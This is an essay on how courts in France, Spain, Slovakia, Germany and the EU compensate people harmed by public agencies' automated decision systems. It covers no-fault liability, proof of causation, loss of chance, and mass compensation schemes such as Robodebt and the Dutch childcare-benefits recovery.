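Equality before public burdens works differently, because it needs no danger and no accident. The state may have intended exactly what happened.

Basilio Couitéas held land in Tunisia, then a French protectorate. In 1908 a court in Sousse gave him the right to expel the people living on it, who considered it theirs since time immemorial. The French government refused to send troops because it expected serious disturbances. Couitéas claimed 4.6 million francs for the years he could not use the land. In the Conseil d'État's *Case Basilio Couitéas* (1923), the judges found that the government had only used its powers to keep order. But they held that someone with a court judgment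 can normally count on the state to enforce it, and that the refusal had lasted so long that he should not bear the loss alone. They sent him back to the minister to settle the amount.

*La Fleurette* (1938) applied the principle to statutes. To protect dairy farmers, Parliament had banned cream substitutes that were not made purely from milk, and a company that made one from milk, groundnut oil and egg yolk had to stop producing it. The Conseil d'État found nothing to suggest that Parliament had meant the company to bear this burden, so the public had to share it.

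The claimant must show that her damage is both abnormal and special. Damage is abnormal, or "grave", if it goes well beyond the inconveniences everyone puts up with, and special if it falls on one person or a limited group. A 2003 decision in the collection *La responsabilite administrative du fait des actes legaux* (2024) concerned fish farmers who had suffered losses from cormorants, which the law protected. The Conseil d'État held that they could claim if their losses were grave and special and exceeded the normal hazards of fish farming.

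This makes the ground much less generous than service fault, which covers any loss, however small. The innocent parent's claim would probably fail, because an occasional check is a normal hazard of claiming a benefit. The baker's loss is serious enough, but the state took nothing from him. It gave limited aid to other firms, and a court may well hold that missing out on such aid is not a public burden.

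In *Sille* (1998), the Conseil d'État refused to find special and abnormal harm where the claimant had been fully aware that the decision was possible, according to the summary in the University of Texas School of Law's *Conseil d'Etat — General Part — State liability — Strict liability*. An agency that publishes its tool's error rate might therefore argue that everyone who applies has accepted the risk. That argument would be weak against a family that depends on the benefit and cannot apply elsewhere, but it would be unfortunate if publishing error rates gave agencies a defence.

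When a statute lets an agency suspend payments on mere suspicion, *La Fleurette* may help the people affected. They could argue that Parliament did not mean them to bear the cost of mistaken suspicions. Parliament can expressly rule out this claim in the statute. But if the statute breaches a treaty, the state must compensate all the resulting losses, including ordinary ones, under *Gardedieu* (2007). Melleray regards that rule as liability for fault, even though it is not called that.

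### A useful tool that harms a small group

The Conseil d'État's study gives an example of how equality before public burdens could apply to AI. In the example, an agency has followed the rules for choosing training data, but its system still seriously harms a well-defined category of people in a few cases, and nobody yet knows how to correct this. The public interest might then justify both letting the agency keep the system and compensating the people it harms.

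Suppose an agency checks claimants' identity by comparing their faces with their documents. The system works for almost everyone, but it repeatedly fails for 40 people with a rare condition that changes the shape of the face. They lose access to their accounts for months, fall behind on the rent and lose €20,000 each. Banning the system would inconvenience millions of people, while compensating the 40 would cost €800,000. They might also have a discrimination claim, particularly if the agency could have offered them an in-person appointment.

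The agency's legal position in this example depends on the state of scientific knowledge, so it can change even if the system does not. Once researchers publish a correction, an agency that keeps using the old version may be at fault, in which case its victims no longer have to show that their losses are grave or special.

Testard thinks the equality ground is even more remote than risk, because software still mainly helps officials decide. This seems irrelevant, because Couitéas lost the use of his land through a decision by ministers, and his loss would have been the same if software had advised them. Testard himself accepts that a decision made with digital tools could fall under the existing rules.

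### When there are too many victims

The requirement of special damage is a problem for claimants when a system makes many mistakes. In *Gardedieu*, Luc Derepas, the legal adviser to the court, asked how anyone could rely on equality when a law harms everyone it applies to. A similar objection could defeat claims when a tool harms many people.

In the earlier example, 2,000 people out of 100,000 wrongly lose €1,500 each. If a statute let the agency suspend payments on suspicion, those stops would be lawful, and the 2,000 might get nothing, because there are a lot of them and a court might find €1,500 too little to be abnormal. The 40 people in the identity check have a good claim, even though the 2,000 together lose nearly four times as much.

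The number of victims need not be decisive. If the principle is equality, it makes sense to compare the victims with the people who bore none of the burden. Only 2% of the people whom the tool assessed lost money, so Derepas's objection does not really apply. The fish farmers' case suggests that "special" can cover a whole trade. But fish farmers are easy to identify as a group, whereas the 2,000 victims may have nothing in common except the error. The Conseil d'État's example involves a well-defined category and a small number of cases, so it offers little support for their claim.

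In France this gap affects lawful suspensions, lawful investigations and wrong predictions, which are the cases where victims most need a no-fault rule.

### Spain and the VioGén ruling

Spanish law appears to avoid this difficulty. The constitution gives people a right to compensation for any injury caused by the operation of public services, except in cases of force majeure. A 2015 statute specifies that this operation may be "normal or abnormal", and excludes harm that the person has a legal duty to bear. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023) explain in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* that the damage must be wrongful, but the state's conduct need not be. The loss must be real, measurable in money and specific to a person or a group. On that wording, 2,000 people could each claim €1,500. The innocent parent would find it harder to claim, because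 the state could argue that citizens have a duty to put up with lawful checks.

The best-known ruling involving an algorithm concerns VioGén, which the interior ministry has used since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form and the system assigns one of five levels: "not appreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines what protection the police give her. Officers may raise it but, according to García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, they usually don't change it. The ministry has not published how the formula weighs the answers.

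In September 2016, a woman in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, a national police force, and asked for a protection order. Her risk was rated "not appreciated", the lowest level, although some accounts describe the rating as low. A judge refused the order, and her husband killed her the following month. In September 2020, Spain's National Court held the state liable, and Courthouse News reports that the court ordered the interior ministry to pay her family €180,000.

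The judgment uses the language of strict liability. In a passage reproduced in Magro Servet (2021), *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, the court says that her family had no duty to bear such a loss, and that the state was directly and objectively liable even if the service had worked normally. But most of the reasoning is about what the police did badly. A doctor had recorded her injuries. She had told the authorities that her husband forced her to have sex, and she had withdrawn an earlier complaint that he had threatened her with a knife. The officers did not look for witnesses or properly check his past in the Dominican Republic. Staff at a municipal equality office had seen how terrified she was of him and were in contact with the Guardia Civil six days before her death, but nobody raised the rating.

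The court took much of this from a dissenting opinion in Spain's Council of State, which advises the government. The Council's majority had wanted to reject the claim. The court accepted that the police had formally followed the protocol, but found that they should have given her more protection.

Estévez Mendoza goes further than the evidence in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* by describing the case as one of liability for a calculation error. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez conclude that nobody can tell whether the formula was wrong as well, because outsiders cannot examine it, and according to the dissenting opinion there was no trace of the completed forms. This uncertainty made no difference to the family, because the ministry runs the system and had to answer for both the formula and the officers.

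The judges had reason to look for failings despite the wording of the statute. The husband killed her, and the state left her unprotected. A court can hardly say that an omission led to a death without saying what someone should have done. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit causes the loss itself, so a Spanish court could apply the no-fault rule more literally in that case.

The Council of State followed the same pattern in another opinion in 2021. VioGén had rated the risk to Itziar Prats as low, and the father of her two daughters later killed the girls. The Council recognised the state's liability for a chain of errors by the system, the police and the courts, and stressed that the police had used an outdated version of VioGén. Using an outdated version would count as carelessness under almost any liability regime.

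### Slovakia and Germany

"No-fault" can also have a narrower meaning than in Spain. Slovakia's Act 514/2003 makes the state pay for harm from an unlawful decision or an incorrect official procedure, whether or not any official was to blame. Because it still requires that error or illegality, the Act is closer to the French rule that illegality is a fault than to *Couitéas*.

Lengyel (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making in Administrative Penal Matters*, applies the Act to an automatic system that fines a driver based on wrongly evaluated data, perhaps because a speed camera was badly calibrated. He thinks this could be an incorrect official procedure if the driver had no effective way to object or the system kept making the same mistake. He leaves open whether the state is strictly liable for a system that acts on its own. If the system only assists an official, he suggests, liability might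 be limited to cases such as poor supervision. This would be odd, because an agency could reduce its liability by having someone approve every fine without reading it. Lengyel worries that such arrangements blur responsibility.

In 1970, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused compensation over traffic lights that showed green in both directions. In 1986 it allowed a claim over the same kind of malfunction, because a North Rhine-Westphalia statute requires public-order authorities to pay for their unlawful measures regardless of fault. The court treated the contradictory green lights as an unlawful measure, although no official had chosen to show them. This is a good precedent for holding an authority liable for what its machine does, but it depends on a state law about public order, so it does not help someone whose benefit a program has stopped.

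### The European Parliament's 2020 proposal

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for anyone who operates a high-risk AI system. The proposal, which the Conseil d'État's study describes, distinguished two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as an agency, has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from running it. A backend operator, often the developer, continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. Both would have needed insurance. For other AI systems, operators could have escaped liability by showing they had taken proper care in choosing, running and updating the system.

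Parliament also wanted to cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. It was thinking more of accidents with drones and driverless vehicles than of refused benefits, and a citizen who had lost a few months' benefits might not have qualified.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder directive that kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove, and left strict liability to a later review. The member states and Parliament did not agree on that text either, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Victims of public AI systems therefore still depend on national law for any general no-fault claim against the agency.

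### Paying without finding anyone to blame

Supporters of no-fault liability point out that victims do not have to identify who was at fault. In the federal lawsuit over MiDAS, the plaintiffs spent years arguing about who had decided what, and a no-fault rule would have made most of that irrelevant. But no-fault claims are still not easy. French claimants must prove that their loss is grave and special instead of proving carelessness, and the VioGén ruling shows that judges may look for mistakes anyway.

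Sharing the cost is also fairer than leaving it with the people unlucky enough to be harmed. Divided among France's 68 million inhabitants, the €3 million in the benefits example comes to less than five cents each. Gawłowicz (2026), in *From Outer Space to Algorithms*, develops a related argument from international space law. States that launch satellites and states that automate decisions both rely on private companies and on technology they cannot fully control, so she sees the state as the "ultimate guarantor" in both fields. She admits that the analogy is loose. A satellite that falls on a farm harms a stranger, while most people harmed by a benefits tool belong to the group it serves. But they did not choose the tool, and they gain little if it saves money by making mistakes about them.

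The main worry is cost. In the 1919 commentary on *Regnault-Desroziers*, the concern was already how many more munitions stores would explode. Melleray quotes a warning that making the state pay for every risk it knowingly accepts would be a Trojan horse for no-fault liability everywhere, since nearly all public activities involve some risk. The requirement of abnormal and special damage exists largely to prevent that, and a cap would also help. Automated errors are easier to budget for than explosions. An agency that has measured its error rate can estimate next year's bill quite well, and if it can't afford that bill, that is important evidence about the tool.

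Another objection is that the victim is never told that anyone did wrong. This hardly matters to a fish farmer, but it matters a great deal to someone whom an agency has falsely accused of fraud, and the public may also need to know that the agency ignored warnings. French law reduces the problem by letting claimants argue fault without losing the chance of no-fault liability. The judge can consider no-fault liability even if the claimant has not raised it, because French procedure treats it as a matter of public policy. An agency that wants to avoid an embarrassing judgment may still offer money without admitting fault, and a claimant who needs the money for rent will often accept.

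## Proving that the system caused the harm

A claimant must prove that the agency caused her loss, whether she relies on service fault, personal fault or no-fault liability. No-fault liability spares her only from proving that anyone behaved badly. Liability law moves a loss from the person who suffered it to whoever caused it, so without a causal link there is no reason for the agency to pay rather than anyone else. Courts, unlike legislatures, have no power to insure people against bad luck in general.

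To test causation, a court compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the type of claim determines what "otherwise" means. In a service-fault claim, the court imagines that the agency had done its duty. The baker whom the rescue fund passed over can demand a comparison with the best possible model only if the agency had a duty to use it. In a personal-fault claim, the court imagines that the official had done nothing wrong and asks, for example, whether the ex-wife's benefit would have continued if the caseworker had not entered a false figure. In a no-fault claim, it imagines that the risky activity or the burden had never existed. The 40 people whom the face-matching system kept out of their accounts needn't show that a better system existed, because they would have had access if the agency had never introduced face matching.

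An agency with discretion can almost always point out that it could lawfully have refused anyway. That shouldn't be enough to defeat a claim, because causation depends on what the agency would actually have done.

### A fixed rule that someone can run again

Causation is easiest to prove when the software follows fixed rules. Suppose a benefit pays €250 a month to households with an income below €1,500. A woman earns €1,400 and also receives a disability allowance of €200 for her son, which the law says the agency must ignore. The program counts it, puts her income at €1,600 and stops the benefit for six months. If someone corrects the code and reruns it on the same data, she qualifies. The mistake therefore cost her €1,500, which she could also have shown by doing the calculation by hand.

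Suppose her file also lists a partner who earns €900 but moved out a year ago. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave her above the limit, so a court that tested them one at a time would conclude that neither had caused her loss. The sensible approach is to compare the actual decision with one that was lawful in every respect, which would correct both mistakes. If the incorrect record came from another public body, she would still do best to sue the agency that made the decision.

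A rerun can also defeat a claim. If the woman really earned €1,700, a correct program would have refused her too.

All of this assumes that the agency kept a copy of the program and the data as they were on the day of the decision. Settings can change without anyone planning it, as the look-back period in HMRC's travel match did, and rerunning a case with the wrong setting would give the wrong answer.

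### A score just below the line

Suppose a town has money for 50 hardship grants of €1,500 and gives them to the applicants whom a machine-learning model ranks as most in need. Nobody has a right to a grant. One applicant ranks 56th, but the town had skipped the retraining its supplier prescribed, so the model used outdated rents.

Running the old model again would only rank her 56th again, so someone has to build the model that the town should have had. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data may rank people near the cutoff differently. An expert could retrain the model 100 times and count how often she reaches the top 50. If she does so in 40 runs, 40% is a reasonable estimate of the chance she lost. The town's expert might choose other data or settings and arrive at 25%. An applicant who came 400th and never reaches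 the top 50 in the new runs has lost nothing, even though the town was just as careless towards him.

### What a 40% chance is worth

If a citizen had a 40% chance of receiving a €1,500 grant, a court that requires proof that she would probably have received it must reject her claim. Under the doctrine of loss of chance, the lost opportunity is itself the damage, and its value is the probability multiplied by the sum at stake, which here is €600.

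Paying each applicant €600 for a lost chance makes total compensation match the total loss in a large group, although no individual lost €600. Each would have received either €1,500 or nothing, which is the basis of the main objection to the doctrine. If 1,000 people in a larger scheme each lose a 40% chance of €1,500, about 400 of them would have been paid, so the group has lost about €600,000, the same amount it costs to pay everyone €600. An all-or-nothing court would award nothing. If the chance were 60%, it would award €1.5 million for a loss of about €900,000.

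French administrative courts accept the doctrine, though not always in this proportional form. In *Centre hospitalier de Vienne* (2007), the Conseil d'État held that a hospital whose fault deprives a patient of a chance of avoiding an injury must pay for the corresponding fraction of the harm. For public contracts, it uses three tiers instead. A bidder whom an agency unlawfully excluded gets nothing if it had no chance of winning, the cost of its bid if it had some chance, and its whole lost profit if it had a serious chance. Someone who applies for a rationed grant is arguably more like the bidder than the patient, so she might get the full €1,500 or only the small cost of applying.

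English courts divide lost-chance cases differently. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), the organiser of a beauty contest failed to give a finalist a proper chance to attend the last round, in which 50 women competed for 12 prizes, and she kept the £100 a jury awarded her. But in *Hotson* (1987), the House of Lords refused to compensate a boy for the 25% chance of recovery he had allegedly lost when a hospital missed his hip injury. The judges treated his prospects as a question of past fact, to be answered yes or no. The grant is closer to the beauty contest, but an English applicant would first have to establish a duty of care. The Dutch Supreme Court also accepts loss of chance, while German courts generally don't.

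An agency should not be able to use the doctrine to reduce a good claim. The woman with the disabled son was entitled to her benefit, so a lawful decision would certainly have given her the money. It does not matter that an official might have had only a 40% chance of spotting the mistake.

### When an official had the last word

An official's signature matters little if the decision was unlawful, because the agency is responsible for both the official and the software. It matters much more when the claimant complains that a bad ranking influenced a lawful choice, or when she sues the developer, because the defendant can then argue that the official considered the case and would have reached the same result anyway.

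One way to test whether the software was really deciding is to look at how often officials departed from its suggestions. Poland used a system to sort unemployed people into groups that affected the support they received, until the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018. Staff rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions, according to *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*. Such a low rate suggests that the software was deciding, but doesn't prove it, because officials have no reason to reject correct suggestions. Suppose a tool gets 2,000 of 100,000 cases wrong and officials change 1,000 of its answers. They may have caught anywhere from none to half of the errors. An agency could find out by adding files with known mistakes to the officials' caseload and counting how many they notice.

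Sometimes the citizen complains that no official looked at the case. The Michigan figures give a rough idea of what a review might have achieved. Reviewers reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and roughly 44% of those involving staff. If the two groups were otherwise alike, human involvement would have prevented about 48% of the wrong findings. They probably weren't alike, since the agency had some reason for sending certain cases to staff, but a court estimating a lost chance would have to work with evidence of this kind.

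EU courts have faced a similar question about who decides. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described its methods in broad terms, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the decisions. The CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that otherwise SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

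The same gap could easily arise between an agency and a private developer. But the ruling concerns duties under data protection law, not causation in a claim for damages. It also depended on a finding of fact that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An agency whose officials often overrule their software could try to distinguish its case from the bank's.

### The evidence, and who has it

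A claimant who wants to reconstruct her case needs several kinds of records, and she usually has none of them except the letter.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Her data as they stood on the day | That a record was wrong | The agency, or the body that supplied the data |
| The program or model version, with its settings | What the system would have done with correct data | The agency or the developer |
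| Test and retraining records | That a properly maintained system would have treated her differently | Often the developer |
| Logs of what the official saw and did | Whether the official made an independent decision | The agency |
| The reasons for the decision | Which condition she supposedly failed | The agency, if anyone recorded them |

These records may be deleted before a citizen sues. The EU's AI Act requires those who use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Grant Bauserman sued Michigan's unemployment agency nine months after it accused him of fraud, so an agency that kept logs for only six months could have deleted his by then.

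French law gives the claimant a good starting point. According to Guglielmi (2023), in *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français*, an agency must explain an individual decision based on an algorithm to someone who asks about it. The agency must disclose, in intelligible form, how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and any weights it applied to that person, and the operations it carried out. It may withhold legally protected secrets.

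The leading EU ruling on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian operator had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her as a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a complex formula isn't enough because few people could understand it. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the claimant may have.

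The judges suggested that a company might explain a score by telling the person how different data would have changed it. This gives a claimant what she needs if her record was wrong, because it shows whether she would have qualified with the correct income. It helps much less if the model was bad, because the grant applicant needs to know how a different model would have scored the same data.

An explanation also has to be true, and the Austrian customer had good reason to doubt hers. One way to check an explanation is to read the code. In Spain, electricity suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on her bill. The supplier enters the customer's details, and BOSCO returns a yes, a no or a message that it could not check, with no reasons for a no. In 2019 Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, found that BOSCO was rejecting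 people who qualified, according to the foundation's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The government gave Civio a technical description of the program but refused to release the source code.

Two lower courts sided with the government. They accepted an official's warning that attackers could use the code to reach tax and social security data and, as Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) recounts, to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The government also argued that BOSCO was only a tool and that courts could still check each decision against the law. That argument is fair for a customer who knows the rules and can prove her income, but less persuasive for thousands of customers who are refused without explanation and assume the refusal is correct.

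In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the government to give Civio the program's code. A description of the program's functions was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check precisely whether the program followed the legal conditions. The judges noted that automation multiplies errors, and that errors are harder to detect when no reasons are given. They thought the government had not shown the security risk clearly enough, and added that openness can make software safer because outsiders find its weaknesses.

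BOSCO applies fixed rules, so an outsider who has the code can find a wrong rule by reading it. An outsider can learn much less from the code of a learned model, because the model's behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training. A claimant would need those weights and perhaps the training data. The case also took almost seven years from Civio's first complaint, which is far too long for someone who has lost her electricity discount. Later claimants may still benefit from what Civio finds.

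French judges can get technical help themselves by appointing an expert or inviting outside specialists to advise them. The Conseil d'État recommends having a pool of independent experts ready, but warns that using them can lengthen a case. Cost is probably a bigger obstacle than delay, because retraining a model 100 times to value a €600 claim makes no sense unless many claimants can share the bill.

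### What Article 82 of the GDPR shifts

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the personal data. For an automated public decision, the controller is normally the agency. It avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

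The Court of Justice first interpreted these conditions in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and a man it had linked to a particular party claimed €1,000 for his annoyance and loss of trust. The judges held that he had to prove actual damage and a causal link to the infringement, but that national courts may not require distress to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

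Later that year, the court ruled in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of millions of people. It held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage even if nobody has yet misused the data. The agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate, and it could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023), the court confirmed that the controller is presumed to be at fault under Article 82.

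Article 82 of the GDPR requires the controller to disprove fault, but the claimant must still prove causation. This still helps the woman whose file listed a partner who had moved out. The GDPR requires the controller to keep accurate data and to show that it complied, so she can rely on the wrong record without finding out who entered it. She can also claim for weeks of worry if she can prove them. The grant applicant gains less, because all her data may have been correct, and she would have to show that skipping the retraining breached the GDPR.

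National courts set the amounts, which may be small. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that an apology can sometimes be sufficient compensation for non-material damage, if it makes up for the harm in full.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

In 2022, the European Commission proposed making causation easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

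The disclosure rule covered high-risk systems. If a defendant disobeyed an order to produce its records, the court would presume the breach of duty that the records were meant to prove. Under the presumption of causation, if a claimant showed that the defendant was at fault and that the fault had probably influenced the system's output, the court would presume that the fault had caused the output unless the defendant proved otherwise. The claimant still had to prove that the output had caused the loss.

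In the grant applicant's case, the court might have presumed that the missed retraining caused her to rank 56th. The town could have tried to rebut this presumption with the expert's results, since she also missed the top 50 in 60 of the 100 runs.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to Inside Global Tech's *The future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), a group of member states strongly opposed the text. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes other governments as indifferent. Some doubted it was necessary when the EU was already extending its product liability rules to software. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Parliament's consumer protection committee also considered it premature. Industry groups welcomed the withdrawal, which the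 Commission made official in October.

Some people suspected American pressure because the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris just before the announcement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that such pressure may have played a part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the text through Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). He argued that it left companies with legal uncertainty and victims facing much more powerful opponents. He also warned that each country would now make its own rules, a concern reported in HR Policy Global's *EU* as well.

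Voss was right that product liability would not fill the gap for most victims of public decisions. The new Product Liability Directive also makes evidence easier to obtain, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not a refused benefit. His own directive also had a large gap. According to one of its recitals, there was no need to cover cases in which a system only gave information or advice to a person who then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace the harm to a human act. But public bodies often have an official sign what the software proposes, and the baker or the grant applicant would then have had to prove causation without the directive's help.

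## How compensation is calculated and paid when thousands are harmed

When an automated system harms thousands of people, assessing each person's loss can cost more than the loss itself. Courts developed the rules on damages for individual claimants who had a lawyer and receipts. Most people harmed by a benefits system have neither, and many need compensation quickly because the agency left them short of money.

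### Losses that are easy and hard to prove

Suppose an agency wrongly reclaims €3,000 from a mother on benefits. The €3,000 is the easiest loss to prove, because the agency's own accounts show it. She needs receipts for consequential losses, which are those caused by being without the money, such as late fees on her rent or selling her car for less than it was worth.

Distress has no market price, so judges award rough sums for it, such as the €1,500 a French corporal received after the Louvois payroll errors disrupted his family's life. Someone claiming for psychiatric injury from a debt needs a diagnosis of a recognised illness and medical evidence that the debt contributed to it. If the person dies, their estate may claim funeral costs, and relatives who become ill as a result may have claims of their own.

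More serious harm tends to be harder to prove. The agency has a complete record of the €3,000, but nobody recorded why her marriage ended. A scheme that pays only for what people can prove will therefore cover bank charges but pay too little for the most serious harm.

### Judgments, settlements and statutes

In theory, individual judgments are the most accurate way to set compensation. But for the 433,000 people with unlawful debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme, they would have taken almost twenty years, even with a hundred judges each deciding one case a day.

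In a class settlement, a few representatives negotiate for everyone, a judge checks that the deal is fair, and people who have not opted out give up their own claims. The government usually knows the most it will have to pay. A scheme created by statute is more flexible, because a legislature can pay people who have no legal claim and can change the terms later. That flexibility makes the final cost much harder to predict.

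### The Robodebt payments

The second Robodebt settlement set aside A$475 million for victims. Beach allowed $35 million of that to go to the company that had funded the case. The company had asked for $71.25 million and has appealed, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026). If the $35 million award stands, about $440 million remains, or roughly $3,500 for each registered claimant.

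Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. What they can get depends on what happened to them.

| What happened | Fixed payment | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| The government collected money on an averaged debt, and the person owed less than it took | $1,750 | None |
| It raised an averaged debt but collected nothing, or no more than the person really owed | $1,000 | Some loss caused by the debt |
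| It asked about income and calculated a debt from the person's own answers | Nothing | Not applicable |
| A person died partly because of a debt, and someone close to them became mentally ill as a result | None, individual assessment only | The relationship, the cause of death and the illness |

People in the first group do not have to prove stress or inconvenience, because people who paid money they did not owe very probably suffered some. Some people in the third group objected that they had done nothing wrong and had been through the same anguish. Beach understood the point but approved excluding them because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them.

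Individual assessment covers further financial losses, up to $20,000 for non-economic loss such as distress, and up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Claimants can also receive interest and aggravated damages, which have no cap. If the claims exceed the money available, the administrator will reduce them all by the same proportion, although the evidence before the court suggested that people would receive close to the full value of their claims. Any money left goes back to the government.

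The last group in the table is new. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* names two mothers, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Relatives in their position need a diagnosis to be compensated, because the settlement does not pay for grief alone.

More accurate compensation takes longer to pay. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the start of the individual payments for mid-2028. Recipients pay no tax on the money and need not report it as income, but they must still report changes in their bank balances and assets, so a payout left in the bank could affect their benefits.

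Administration has a separate allowance of up to $60 million, or about $480 for each registered claimant, which is more than a quarter of the larger fixed payment. Gordon Legal, the law firm that brought the case, will run the scheme with about 70 paralegals. Two lawyers the court appointed to test the proposals narrowly favoured inviting other firms to bid. Beach refused, partly because many victims are vulnerable and an accounting firm might prefer "algorithmic procedures".

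### Why 125,000 registrations give only a rough claim rate

About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. That is 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Beach gives a registration rate of 34.4%, which implies that fewer people were eligible.

Neither percentage is a claim rate, meaning the share of the harm for which people claim and receive compensation. Some people who registered will turn out to be ineligible or unable to show a loss. The percentages also count people instead of harm. The 29% may account for most of the harm if those who suffered most were the most likely to register, but much less if they were too ill or too frightened of official letters to register. The government had already refunded debts and distributed the first $112 million without making people register, so people could recover much of their financial loss without making a claim.

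Beach thought the rate was little evidence of whether victims liked the settlement. Publicity should have raised it, but many victims struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. The notices also came from Services Australia, the renamed department that had demanded the false debts, which probably lowered the rate.

### What the Dutch algorithm did, and what the law did

An algorithm played a part in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, and many accounts blame it. From 2013, the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

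But the model only influenced whom officials checked. Most of the damage came from officials reclaiming a full year's benefit when parents couldn't prove they had paid their entire share of the childcare costs. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €10,000, and a mother could prove that she had paid €1,800 of her €2,000 share. The tax authority could reclaim the whole €10,000 over the missing €200. The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court for these cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

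Official practice made things worse. *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, a guide from Herstel Toeslagen, the organisation that compensates parents, describes how officials investigated groups of parents for fraud and stopped their benefits before assessing the evidence. They also reclaimed a year's benefit because a receipt was missing for one month, and refused some parents a personal payment plan.

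The compensation scheme covers wrongs from 2005 onwards, eight years before the model came into use. Without the nationality indicator, the model would have selected some different families for checks, but the same rules would have applied to them. The algorithm therefore helps to explain which families were harmed, but does much less to explain why the harm was so severe.

### €30,000 for every affected parent

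In December 2020 the Dutch government promised to pay each affected household €30,000 as soon as possible. A parent qualified if the authority had wrongly stopped or reclaimed at least €1,500 in benefit, or had refused a personal payment plan for a debt of that size. The government expected €30,000 to be enough for about half the parents. Parents could keep the full amount even if they had lost less, and could have their case fully reviewed and receive the difference if they had lost more.

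*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the Dutch finance ministry's regular progress report, explains how the review calculates compensation. For material loss, a parent receives 25% of the amount she was deprived of. For distress, she receives €500 for every six months from the start of her problems until the government decides her case. A parent who lost €10,000 and waited ten years for a decision would therefore receive €2,500 plus €10,000. Adding back the original €10,000 brings the total to €22,500, which is below the €30,000 minimum, so she receives €30,000. For parents above the minimum, each year of official delay adds €1,000 to their compensation.

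By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had registered, and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. Those recognised received an average of €40,418, and 61% of them received no more than €30,000. The full review recognised about 14,740 parents whom the quick first check had missed. Parents had lodged 19,903 objections to various kinds of decisions, and 11,200 of these objections had been closed. When officials formally decided an objection, they upheld it wholly or partly 37% of the time.

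### Actual losses and a budget near €12 billion

These payments add up to about €1.8 billion. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in October 2026 that the budget for the whole recovery was approaching €12 billion, although the government had not yet spent all of it. Beyond these payments, the budget has to cover larger losses, parents' debts, help from municipalities, payments to children and former partners, and administration.

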